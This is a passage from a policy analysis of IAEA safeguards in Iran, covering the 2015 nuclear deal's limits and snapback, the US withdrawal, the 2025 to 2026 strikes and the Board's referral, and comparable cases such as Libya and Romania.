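By January 2006 the IAEA had information about tests of high explosives and the design of a missile re-entry vehicle, the part that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. Inspectors had also seen a 15-page document in Iran on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in bombs. Iran said its suppliers had provided the document without being asked, and called the information about explosives and missiles baseless.

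In 2007 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a plan to settle the remaining questions, and ElBaradei reported by February 2008 that Iran had resolved most of them. The question of possible weapons work remained open. American intelligence agencies had concluded in November 2007 that Iran's military had worked on nuclear weapons until the autumn of 2003 and then stopped. In November 2011 the IAEA published a detailed account of the evidence, in which it described an organized weapons effort before the end of 2003 and said that some of the work might have continued afterward.

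Part of the evidence concerned Parchin, a large military site near Tehran. The agency believed that in 2000 Iran had installed a steel chamber for explosives tests in a building there. Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005 and found nothing, but they had not gone to that building. When the agency asked to see it in early 2012, Iran refused.

In the IAEA's *Communication dated 12 September 2013 received from the Permanent Mission* (2013), Iran said that inspectors had agreed to settle the rules of the investigation first, then asked for access to Parchin before doing so. It said it had offered access on two other topics, detonator development and the setting off of high explosives, but the IAEA team declined. Iran also wanted copies of the documents used against it and a promise that each topic would be closed after discussion. The demand for documents was reasonable in principle, but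 much of the agency's evidence came from intelligence services that would not let it hand over copies.

While the two sides argued, satellite images showed workers demolishing structures around the suspected building, removing soil and later laying asphalt. The IAEA warned that this would seriously weaken its ability to find out what had happened there.

The agency's legal position was also uncertain. Tests with conventional explosives may involve no nuclear material, and ElBaradei had told the Board in 2006 that the agency had limited authority to investigate weapons work without a link to such material. The agency could have requested a special inspection but never did, and Board members disagreed about how far its rights of access went. Ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 produced no agreement.

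### What the sanctions achieved

The sanctions did not make Iran suspend enrichment. By November 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, of which roughly 10,000 were running. It had over 7,000 kilograms of gas enriched to less than 5 percent, and nearly 200 kilograms enriched to about 20 percent.

The Council's ban on nuclear supplies probably slowed the programme. Iran still depended mainly on a centrifuge design from the 1970s, and had trouble obtaining materials for better ones. Sabotage also contributed, including the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed perhaps 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2009.

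Most of the economic damage came later, from American and European sanctions that went far beyond the Council's. From late 2011 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil, and in July 2012 the EU stopped buying it. Iran's oil exports fell by about half, its currency lost more than half its value, and its economy shrank by more than 6 percent in a year. Medicine was exempt, but hospitals ran short of some drugs because banks were afraid to process the payments. The UN resolutions made it easier for other governments to justify such measures, and Resolution 1929 noted a possible link between Iran's energy income and its nuclear work.

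Supporters of pressure point out that Hassan Rouhani, who had negotiated the 2003 suspension, won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to ease the sanctions. By November Iran had signed an interim deal that froze much of its programme.

Others argue that a change in US policy was decisive. American officials had met Iranians secretly in Oman before Rouhani's election and signalled that the United States might accept limited enrichment in Iran. The Security Council had demanded a full suspension of enrichment since 2006, and Iran had refused under every level of sanctions. On this view, governments could have limited Iran to about 3,000 centrifuges in 2005, but instead pursued sanctions for eight years while Iran built 19,000.

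The 2005 offer might not have lasted, since Iran was still hiding its past weapons work and had little to lose by expanding its program later. The harshest sanctions had been in force for less than two years when serious talks began, so the failure of the weaker ones does not show that pressure was useless. The oil sanctions probably explain why Iran wanted a deal quickly, but Iran agreed to one only after the United States stopped insisting that it give up enrichment altogether.

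## Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal

On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran could keep enriching uranium, but only within numerical limits that are not in its safeguards agreement. In return, the other governments would lift most of their nuclear sanctions. The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty. Six days later the UN Security Council endorsed it in *Resolution 2231* (2015), which has the full text attached.

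### The limits and their expiry dates

Most of the deal's limits began on 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps and sanctions relief started.

| Subject | Terms | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, all at Natanz | January 2026 |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | January 2031 |
| Enriched stock | 300 kg of uranium gas, or the equivalent | January 2031 |
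| Underground plant at Fordow | No uranium, at most 1,044 centrifuges | January 2031 |
| Reprocessing, uranium and plutonium metal | None | January 2031 |
| Timetable for access disputes | 24 days | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | Continuous | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | From production or import to conversion | January 2041 |

Together, the limits on centrifuges and stock lengthened Iran's breakout time to about a year, from the two to three months American officials had estimated before the deal. One of Iran's oldest centrifuges does a little under one separative work unit a year, so the 5,060 permitted by the deal could do about 4,500. Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,600 units. The permitted stock would have saved some of that work, but it contained only about 7 kilograms of uranium-235,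 compared with 25 in a significant quantity.

Iran had to scale back its nuclear program before it received the main sanctions relief. By January 2016 it had disposed of 98 percent of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about two-thirds of the total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It also removed the core of the unfinished reactor at Arak. The deal required Iran to fill the core vessel with concrete, rebuild the reactor so that it would not make weapons-grade plutonium, and send all its spent fuel abroad.

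### Monitoring beyond ordinary safeguards

Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material, so they do not cover new centrifuges, which contain none. A government could therefore build thousands of centrifuges unobserved and install them in a secret plant. Under the deal, Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of its rotor tubes and bellows, the fast-spinning parts that are hardest to make, and declare the equipment that produced them. Inspectors counted the parts and kept the equipment under surveillance. They also tracked uranium ore concentrate from the mills to the conversion plant, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed a secret source of uranium as well.

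Inspectors could visit declared plants daily and use instruments that measured enrichment continuously. Iran again applied the Additional Protocol and agreed to report new facilities early. It also agreed not to do certain work on nuclear weapons, even if no nuclear material was involved. Ordinary safeguards do not clearly cover weapons work without nuclear material.

For undeclared sites, the deal set deadlines:

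1. The IAEA explained its concern and asked Iran for clarification. If the answer was inadequate, it could request access in writing.
2. Iran and the agency had 14 days from that request to agree on access or another way to settle the matter.
3. If they failed, a commission of the deal's participants had up to seven days to decide what Iran should do. Five of its eight members were enough.
4. Iran had three days to comply.

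The eight members were Iran, the six governments and the EU. The United States, the three European governments and the EU could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China.

Critics objected that 24 days gave Iran time to clean a site. Uranium is hard to remove completely, as inspectors had found at the renovated Kalaye workshop in 2003. Equipment for testing explosives is easier to take away, so the timetable was a weaker safeguard against that kind of work. Still, the IAEA had no such deadline before the deal, and had spent well over a year asking to see one building at Parchin.

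The deal also required Iran and the IAEA to finish their inquiry into Iran's past weapons work. The agency delivered its final assessment on 2 December 2015, and the Board closed the matter 13 days later, according to the Congressional Research Service. The assessment's conclusions were close to those the agency had published in 2011. Governments on the Board accepted an incomplete account of the weapons work to secure the deal's limits on Iran's nuclear program.

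### How snapback worked

Snapback was the procedure for restoring the UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal. A government with a complaint first took it to the participants' commission and, if necessary, to foreign ministers or an advisory panel. That stage was supposed to take about 35 days. Resolution 2231 then set out the following steps:

1. A participant notified the Security Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another participant.
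2. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member had proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the Council did not adopt the resolution, its six earlier resolutions on Iran took effect again at the end of the 30 days.

The deal's snapback procedure reversed the Security Council's usual voting rule. Governments that want sanctions normally need nine votes and no veto, but under this procedure the governments that wanted to keep sanctions relief had to meet that requirement. The United States, Britain or France could therefore veto continued relief, and Russia and China had no way to block the return of sanctions.

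Russia and China thus gave up in advance their power to block the return of sanctions on Iran. Goldschmidt had wanted the permanent members to make a similar commitment covering every state. The Iran commitment covered one country for ten years and could restore only sanctions that Russia and China had already supported. The resolution also stated that the deal set no precedent for other states.

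Snapback was too blunt for small violations, since all six resolutions would return together unless the Council decided otherwise. Iran had also stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. A government that used snapback therefore risked losing the limits and the extra inspections.

### Iranian compliance and American withdrawal

According to the Congressional Research Service, every official report until July 2019 from the IAEA, the UN, the EU and the participants other than the United States indicated that Iran was complying. Iran twice exceeded the guideline for heavy water in 2016, each time by less than a tonne, and then corrected the excess. In October 2018 the IAEA's Director General said that inspectors had been able to visit every site they needed to.

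President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. By November the United States had restored its sanctions, including penalties for foreign companies that bought Iranian oil or dealt with Iranian banks. European governments set up a payment channel to keep some trade going, but most companies would not risk losing access to the American market.

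The deal gave Iran little protection against the United States reimposing sanctions. Iran could complain to the Joint Commission, but it had no equivalent of snapback to make the United States lift them again. Its only real remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments.

Iran waited a year, then began reducing its commitments in stages. President Hassan Rouhani relied on paragraph 26 of the deal, which records Iran's position that it could reduce its commitments "in whole or in part" if American sanctions returned. The US government accepted that the deal allowed this. In July 2019 the EU's foreign policy chief said that none of the remaining participants considered Iran's first steps significant.

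| Date | Iran's step | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the limits on stock and enrichment level | The United States ended its last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow | European efforts to restore trade had failed |
| January 2020 | Renounced the limit on centrifuges | The United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani |
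| January 2021 | Enriched to 20 percent | Assassins killed a leading Iranian nuclear scientist |
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring | Parliament had ordered this after the same killing |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60 percent | Sabotage damaged the plant at Natanz |
| June 2022 | Removed 27 IAEA cameras | The Board criticized Iran's lack of cooperation |

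Some of these steps did more lasting damage than others. Iran could dilute or export its extra uranium if the deal revived, but its engineers would keep what they had learned about advanced centrifuges. The gaps in monitoring were also permanent. In February 2021 Iran agreed to let some cameras keep running but said it would withhold the recordings until sanctions ended, and the IAEA never received them. After June 2022 many of the cameras were gone. The agency lost continuity of knowledge about how many rotors and bellows Iran had made, so it could no longer rule out a hidden store of centrifuges.

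Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants and quickly detected each major step there. By February 2025 they had measured about 275 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about six bombs if Iran enriched it further. From 2019 inspectors also found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. Iran's failure to explain the traces breached its safeguards agreement, which is separate from the deal, and contributed to the Board's noncompliance finding in June 2025.

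Talks on reviving the deal began in April 2021 and broke down the following year. Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave the deal again under its next president, but President Joe Biden could not give one.

### The use of snapback in 2025

The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. The other parties replied that it had lost the right to do so when it left the deal (Jewish Insider, 2025). Most Council members agreed, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

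Britain, France and Germany started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not notify the Security Council until 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Snapback was their last strong means of pressure, and it was due to expire on 18 October. In the notice, they cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit, according to *Iran* (2025) by Security Council Report, an organization that follows the Council's work.

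The three governments offered to postpone the deadline if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They later said Iran had not engaged seriously. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, Iran's foreign minister said Iran had made workable proposals.

On 19 September a Council draft to continue the sanctions relief failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal for six months failed by the same margin. Neither draft received the nine votes needed to pass, so no veto was necessary. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27–28 September. The EU and Britain also restored their own, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran* (2025).

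Russia and China do not accept that the use of snapback was legal. They and Iran argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use it by siding with the United States, keeping some of their own sanctions and not completing the dispute procedure. Russia and China also say that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's involvement.

The argument about expiry depends on the argument about the Europeans' standing, because Resolution 2231 cancels its own expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. The resolution's wording favours the Europeans on standing. To give notice, a participant need only believe that another has seriously failed to perform, and Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal. Russia and China have a fairer complaint about the resolution's spirit, since Iran stopped complying only after the promised economic benefits had largely disappeared.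 The resolution did not give anyone the power to settle such a dispute.

### Enforcement in 2026

The restored resolutions reimpose asset freezes, arms bans and missile restrictions, along with the demand that Iran suspend all enrichment. Britain told the UN General Assembly that these measures bind every member state, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026).

Russia and China have nevertheless blocked much of the UN's enforcement of the sanctions. The Council's sanctions committee, which works by consensus, held no meetings between late September 2025 and early June 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). It handled 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, and each time Russia and China wrote that they did not recognize the committee. It failed to approve an American update to the sanctions list and eight candidates for the expert panel,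 apparently because Russia and China opposed them.

By August the wider dispute had left the Security Council without agreed committee leaders for a record eight months (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council*, 2026). In September, when Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, the panel had existed for a year without any members.

As a result, nobody at the UN is investigating violations independently. The United States accuses Russia of breaching the sanctions by sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, according to an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster. One option is a monitoring team outside the UN like the one for North Korea, the Associated Press reported in *Russia and China veto US proposal* (2026). By October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral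 body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

The restored UN measures probably added little to the economic pressure on Iran, because American sanctions had restricted its oil sales and banking since 2018. They could have a larger effect on arms and missile supplies, but that would depend mostly on Russia and China, the most important suppliers.

### Whether the limits could have lasted

Supporters of the deal can point out that Iran had kept adding centrifuges in defiance of the UN Security Council, but dismantled most of that capacity within months once sanctions relief depended on the IAEA's confirmation. Inspectors could verify the result because the deal limited things they could count and measure. Iran stayed within the main limits for more than three years, including a year after the United States withdrew.

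Critics answer that the limits were temporary. FDD (2020) stressed that the UN arms embargo would end in 2020, the missile restrictions in 2023 and many nuclear restrictions by 2031. If every government had complied with the deal, Iran could have started installing more powerful centrifuges at Natanz in 2026. From 2031 it could have enriched any amount of uranium to any level under safeguards, and its breakout time could have fallen back to weeks. Some of the monitoring would have continued, but the programme would have been much larger.

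A 15-year deal was worth having if the alternative was no limits, and governments could have used the time to negotiate another. But the expiry dates gave the deal's American opponents a reason to leave early, and once the United States withdrew, Iran had a reason to stop complying. It is impossible to tell from the record whether Iran would have kept to the limits until 2031 if the United States had stayed.

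A formal treaty might have been politically harder to abandon. But it would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, and in 2015 most senators opposed the deal.

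## Iran since June 2025: breach finding, war and a second referral

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement for the second time. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. Almost eighteen months later, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed plants, and the IAEA could not say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was.

### The finding of June 2025

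Most of the conduct behind the finding was more than 20 years old. The agency had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. According to the resolution, the sites were part of an organized secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran then kept leftover material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. The agency does not know where it went after that.

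Inspectors also could not account for some of the uranium from secret uranium metal experiments between 1995 and 2000. They could not tell whether Iran had used up the material from these old projects, mixed it into its declared stock or kept it hidden.

The Board had passed five resolutions since June 2020 calling on Iran to cooperate. In the sixth, it found Iran in breach and accused it of cleaning up sites and giving inspectors explanations that were not technically credible. Iran maintained that it had declared everything it was required to. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and Grossi told CNN the following week that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

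### The attacks and the end of inspections

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the bombing began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Inspections had therefore already stopped when, on 2 July, President Masoud Pezeshkian signed into force a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

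Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. The table shows what has happened to inspections at each group of them. It is based mainly on Grossi's June 2026 report to the IAEA Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*.

| Declared facilities | Attacks of June 2025 | Inspectors' access since then |
|---|---|---|
| Two enrichment plants at Natanz and one at Fordow | Hit | None |
| Four plants at Isfahan that process uranium or make fuel | Hit | None |
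| Unfinished heavy-water reactor near Arak | Hit | None |
| A fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan | Hit, according to Iran | None |
| Three reactor units at Bushehr | Unaffected | Occasional visits |
| Ten others, mostly research reactors and laboratories | Unaffected | Visits to many by November 2025, none since 28 February 2026 |

The fourth enrichment plant is a particular problem because inspectors have never seen it. The agency had planned a visit for June 2025 but cancelled it when the bombing started. It still does not know the plant's exact location, so it cannot check Iran's statement that the plant was attacked. In February 2026 it offered to begin by examining the design information at an office in Tehran, but Iran did not arrange this.

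### The uranium that inspectors lost track of

The agency's last figure for Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium is 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency estimated the other 8 kilograms from information from Iran and how its plants had been running. Iran also had 184.1 kilograms enriched to 20 percent and more than 8,400 kilograms enriched to 5 percent or less, all as uranium gas.

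Much of the enriched uranium probably survived the strikes, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance. The images could not show whether the vehicles were moving uranium, repairing the site or guarding it.

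The material is easy to hide. Enrichment plants use uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature, and 440.9 kilograms of uranium in this form would take up only about 130 litres. Iran would have to divide it among many small containers for safety, but a few vehicles could carry them.

Since the attacks, the IAEA has not checked any seals or viewed any recordings at the bombed sites. It has therefore lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium, and even full access would not completely restore that continuity.

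If inspectors eventually dig out and weigh only 400 of the 441 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium, the missing 41 kilograms would be nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Some of it might have leaked from crushed containers, and some might have gone to a secret workshop. Inspectors could look for contamination and compare Iran's records with the wreckage, but they would no longer have a sealed room and a continuous recording to establish where the uranium went.

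### The Cairo agreement

On 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections at all declared facilities. Iran also agreed to report on the bombed plants and the nuclear material in them, which its safeguards agreement already required. Less than three weeks later, snapback restored the UN sanctions on Iran.

The agreement had some effect. Grossi said in a statement published by the IAEA (2025) that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities by 19 November. But Iran had not let them into the bombed plants or sent the report on the material there.

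The Board responded on 20 November with a resolution that demanded precise information about the uranium "without delay" and told Grossi to report every quarter on the stock's location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment level. The vote was 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) attributes this to the resolution.

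Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board that the American and Israeli attacks had created the situation (Najafi 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). The Board may have lost some access to undamaged sites by pressing Iran. It lost less at the bombed sites, because Iran had not let inspectors use the Cairo procedures there in ten weeks.

### The war of 2026 and the June memorandum

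On 29 January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. Iran answered that past attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "materially impracticable", and that resuming them would conflict with its essential security.

The United States and Iran were negotiating through intermediaries at the time. Grossi attended their talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its inspections for the second time.

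Satellite images later showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to Iran's heavy-water production plant. They also showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor. Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1 June for a three-day visit, with Iran's cooperation.

In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum of broad agreements in principle to end the war. On 24 June Grossi said inspections would go ahead and he was working on the arrangements, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

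No inspections took place that summer. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Sounds Alarm on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), Grossi said on 7 September that there was "no engagement" with Iran and that Tehran had indicated it would not cooperate until it had a broader political agreement. Grossi had evidently expected the memorandum to bring inspectors back, but Iran treated their return as part of a final settlement, which the two governments had not reached.

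By then the fighting was intensifying again. In the week of the Board's September meeting, American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to ABC News.

### The resolutions of June and September 2026

On 10 June, shortly before the memorandum, the Board had told Iran to give the agency a complete inventory of its nuclear material and all the access needed to check it. Twenty-one members voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Niger) voted against, and ten abstained. The Board did not allow Venezuela to take part, according to the Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026).

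In its June 2025 resolution, adopted before the bombing, the Board "finds" that Iran's failures constitute noncompliance. In the June 2026 resolution, published by the IAEA, it only "recalls" this finding. The Arms Control Association misdates the finding to June 2026 and links it to the blocked access after the bombing. The date matters because Iran maintains that its alleged violations resulted from the attacks.

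On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The same three members voted against, eight abstained, and one was barred from voting over unpaid dues. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which sponsored the resolution, told the Board that the resolution served "one narrow purpose", to carry out the reporting duty the Board had put off since June 2025. In the same statement, published by the UK government, they said a referral did not rule out a diplomatic solution.

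Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said there was no basis for a referral because Iran had not been in noncompliance, bne IntelliNews reported. He complained that the resolution did not acknowledge the attacks and said about a third of the Board had not supported it.

Baghaei's argument does not rebut the original finding, which the Board made before the bombing began and based on uranium traces the agency had been asking about for years. It applies better to the resolution's newer complaint that the agency cannot verify Iran's declared material. Both the bombing and Iran's refusal to cooperate contributed to the agency's inability to do so.

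### The Security Council's response

The day after the referral, China and Russia again rejected the legitimacy of the Council committee that oversees sanctions on Iran, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026). The following week they vetoed the renewal of the committee's panel of experts.

The UN General Assembly discussed the matter on 1 October, because since 2022 it has had to meet within ten working days of any veto. Global Issues reported that a Chinese diplomat blamed the dispute on the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and on "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations". The EU's representative argued that the UN needed the panel more than ever. The Assembly cannot override a veto, though it can make a permanent member explain one.

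The Council met to discuss Iran's nuclear programme on 27 October. Grossi urged Iran to admit inspectors "without any further delay", according to Al-Monitor. Russia questioned whether the meeting was legal and China criticized American policy, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The referral has not led to new sanctions. The Council's older sanctions were already back in force, and Russia and China were refusing to recognize them.

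### Inspections at the end of 2026

When the Board met on 19 November, Grossi reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Reuters, 2026). Iran refused to accept what it called unlimited inspections while it remained under military threat. Najafi said that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim instead of the aggressor (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

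Visits to the Bushehr power station maintain some contact between Iran and the IAEA, but Bushehr is the least useful site for answering the questions about a bomb. None of the missing uranium enriched to 60 percent was there, and the visits provide no information about the tunnels at Isfahan or the enrichment plants.

The IAEA cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, whether enrichment continues or how many centrifuges Iran has. In September 2026 Pezeshkian told Fox News that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in New York that month, but diplomacy remained stalled.

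Unlike North Korea, Iran has not withdrawn from the NPT, so its safeguards agreement remains in force and inspectors still have a legal right to return.

### Whether the finding was a pretext for war

Iranian officials accused the IAEA of giving Israel an excuse to attack. The timing of the breach finding made the accusation believable to many people. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes the finding as the apparent start of an escalation that ended in the airstrikes.

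The Board's vote probably did not cause the attack, because no country could prepare such a large operation in a day. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024. The finding may still have made the attack easier to defend in public, although it concerned only Iran's failure to cooperate over old nuclear material, and the Board had also expressed support for the talks between Iran and the United States.

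The Board could hardly have avoided this risk by staying silent. In 2003 the agency reported that it had found no revived nuclear programme in Iraq, but a US-led coalition still invaded. If the Board withheld findings whenever a government might use them to justify force, it would also be most lenient with the states in the most dangerous disputes.

The attacks made cooperation with inspectors look riskier. Israel bombed Iran's declared plants while Iran was still admitting inspectors to them. Another government in Iran's position might conclude that openness brings no protection, or even that it helps an attacker choose targets.

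### Whether safeguards can lapse under attack

Western governments and the IAEA hold that Iran may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), four Western governments accept that safety concerns affected inspections, but they cite the agency's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevents inspectors from reaching the bombed facilities.

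Iran replies that the war makes it impossible to admit inspectors, as Najafi told the Board in September (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Apart from the hazards of damaged buildings and unexploded bombs, reporting the uranium's exact location would create a security risk. The report would reach the IAEA's Board, where the United States has a seat, and could show American and Israeli forces where to strike next.

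That is a serious reason for special arrangements, such as delaying publication of the locations or moving the material under IAEA seal to a place that both sides agree not to attack, but a weaker one for refusing nearly everything. Iran could have let inspectors into undamaged laboratories during quieter periods, as it did in late 2025. It could also have given the agency a confidential estimate of how much uranium survived, without saying where it was.

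Iran's offer to resume inspections as part of a political agreement also undercuts its claim that they are impossible. A peace deal would make visits safer, but Iran is using access as a bargaining chip as well. This is understandable, since it has few others left, but the IAEA fears it because safeguards duties do not really bind a state that may trade them away whenever it is under pressure.

The Western position has a weakness too, because the United States is asking the Board to uphold the law against Iran while bombing the country. On the first day of the attacks, Grossi reminded the Board that the IAEA's General Conference had declared armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law and the agency's Statute. The agency has no more power to enforce that principle against the United States or Israel than to enforce safeguards against Iran.

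### Whether the strikes delayed a bomb

The attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and Iran can no longer make highly enriched uranium there. Israel also killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists. In an early assessment leaked that June, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated the delay at one to two years.

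Inspections had not slowed production. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew by more than half between February and June 2025, while inspectors visited and measured it. Supporters of the strikes can therefore argue that the bombing slowed production when inspections could not.

But the surviving uranium matters more than the lost plants if Iran wants only a few bombs. Starting from uranium enriched to 60 percent, Iran would need only about 60 separative work units to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, assuming the leftover material is still enriched to about 20 percent. That is about 1 percent of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. A set of 164 centrifuges of Iran's oldest type could do it in about five months. More advanced centrifuges would take far less time.

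A secret workshop of that size would be hard to find, and nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges the country has in storage. But Iran would still need to build and power the workshop, convert the uranium to metal and assemble a weapon while foreign intelligence agencies looked for signs of the work. Those agencies had penetrated Iran deeply enough to locate its scientists, so the effort might well fail.

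The second war provides little further evidence. After three months of fighting, the IAEA had made no major changes to its assessment of Iran's programme, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). The new attacks may have achieved little, or inspectors may have had no access to measure their effects. The decision to attack again after eight months does suggest that the United States and Israel did not think the first strikes had solved the problem.

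The strikes are better compared with the 2015 deal than with inspections alone, because the deal combined inspections with limits on what Iran could own. Iran gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and most of its centrifuges under the deal, and inspectors could confirm this. The strikes wrecked more machinery than the deal removed, but they left a stock of uranium far closer to weapons-grade than the deal allowed, with no inspectors there to count it.

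That deal was no longer available in June 2025, and nobody can know whether the talks under way at the time would have produced another. The strikes have probably delayed a large Iranian arsenal by more than continued inspections would have. It is less clear whether they have delayed a first bomb by more, because Iran may need only a small part of the uranium it already has, and other governments would now probably get less warning.

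## Five other cases, and what explains the different outcomes

Besides Iraq, North Korea and Iran, the Secretariat has reported five states to the Board for violations, and none of the five has a nuclear weapon. Romania and Libya admitted their violations, South Korea and Egypt cooperated and avoided a formal finding, and Syria hid its work until its government fell. The Board closed its fifteen-year-old case against Syria on 9 September 2026, the same day it reported Iran to the Security Council.

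### Romania and Libya

Romania's breach involved about 100 milligrams of plutonium, one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity. Scientists at a research reactor in Pitești had separated it in 1985, under the Communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, without declaring it. According to Findlay, the government that replaced Ceaușescu discovered this and asked the IAEA for a special inspection in April 1992. Inspectors confirmed the story in May, and in June Hans Blix told the Board that a state had to keep its agreement even when the amounts were small. The Board was satisfied that Romania had put matters right and had Blix report the case to the Security Council "for information purposes". Mohamed ElBaradei, then Blix's adviser, later wrote that the new government had wanted to discredit Ceaușescu further.

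Libya had much more to disclose. For years it had bought centrifuge equipment and weapon design documents from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, it announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States removed most of the sensitive equipment and documents, but they stayed under IAEA seal until inspectors had finished checking Libya's account against them.

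The Board found Libya in noncompliance in March 2004 and reported it to the Security Council in the same terms it had used for Romania. Findlay writes that Libya wanted assurance that no Council member would treat the report as grounds for an attack, and that other governments hoped Iran would notice how well a cooperative state was treated.

Goldschmidt lists what Libya gained. The United States lifted some sanctions in April 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. France signed a civilian nuclear agreement with Libya in 2007, and in 2008 Libya joined the Security Council. That September the Board agreed that inspectors could treat the country as a routine case.

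### South Korea and Egypt

In August 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, South Korea reported to the agency that scientists at a state laboratory had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. Inspectors following up learned of other undeclared work, including a plutonium separation experiment in the early 1980s. The government said it had not known about any of this. But Goldschmidt points out that South Korea had refused requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003, and that in 1999 it had not acknowledged the plutonium experiment.

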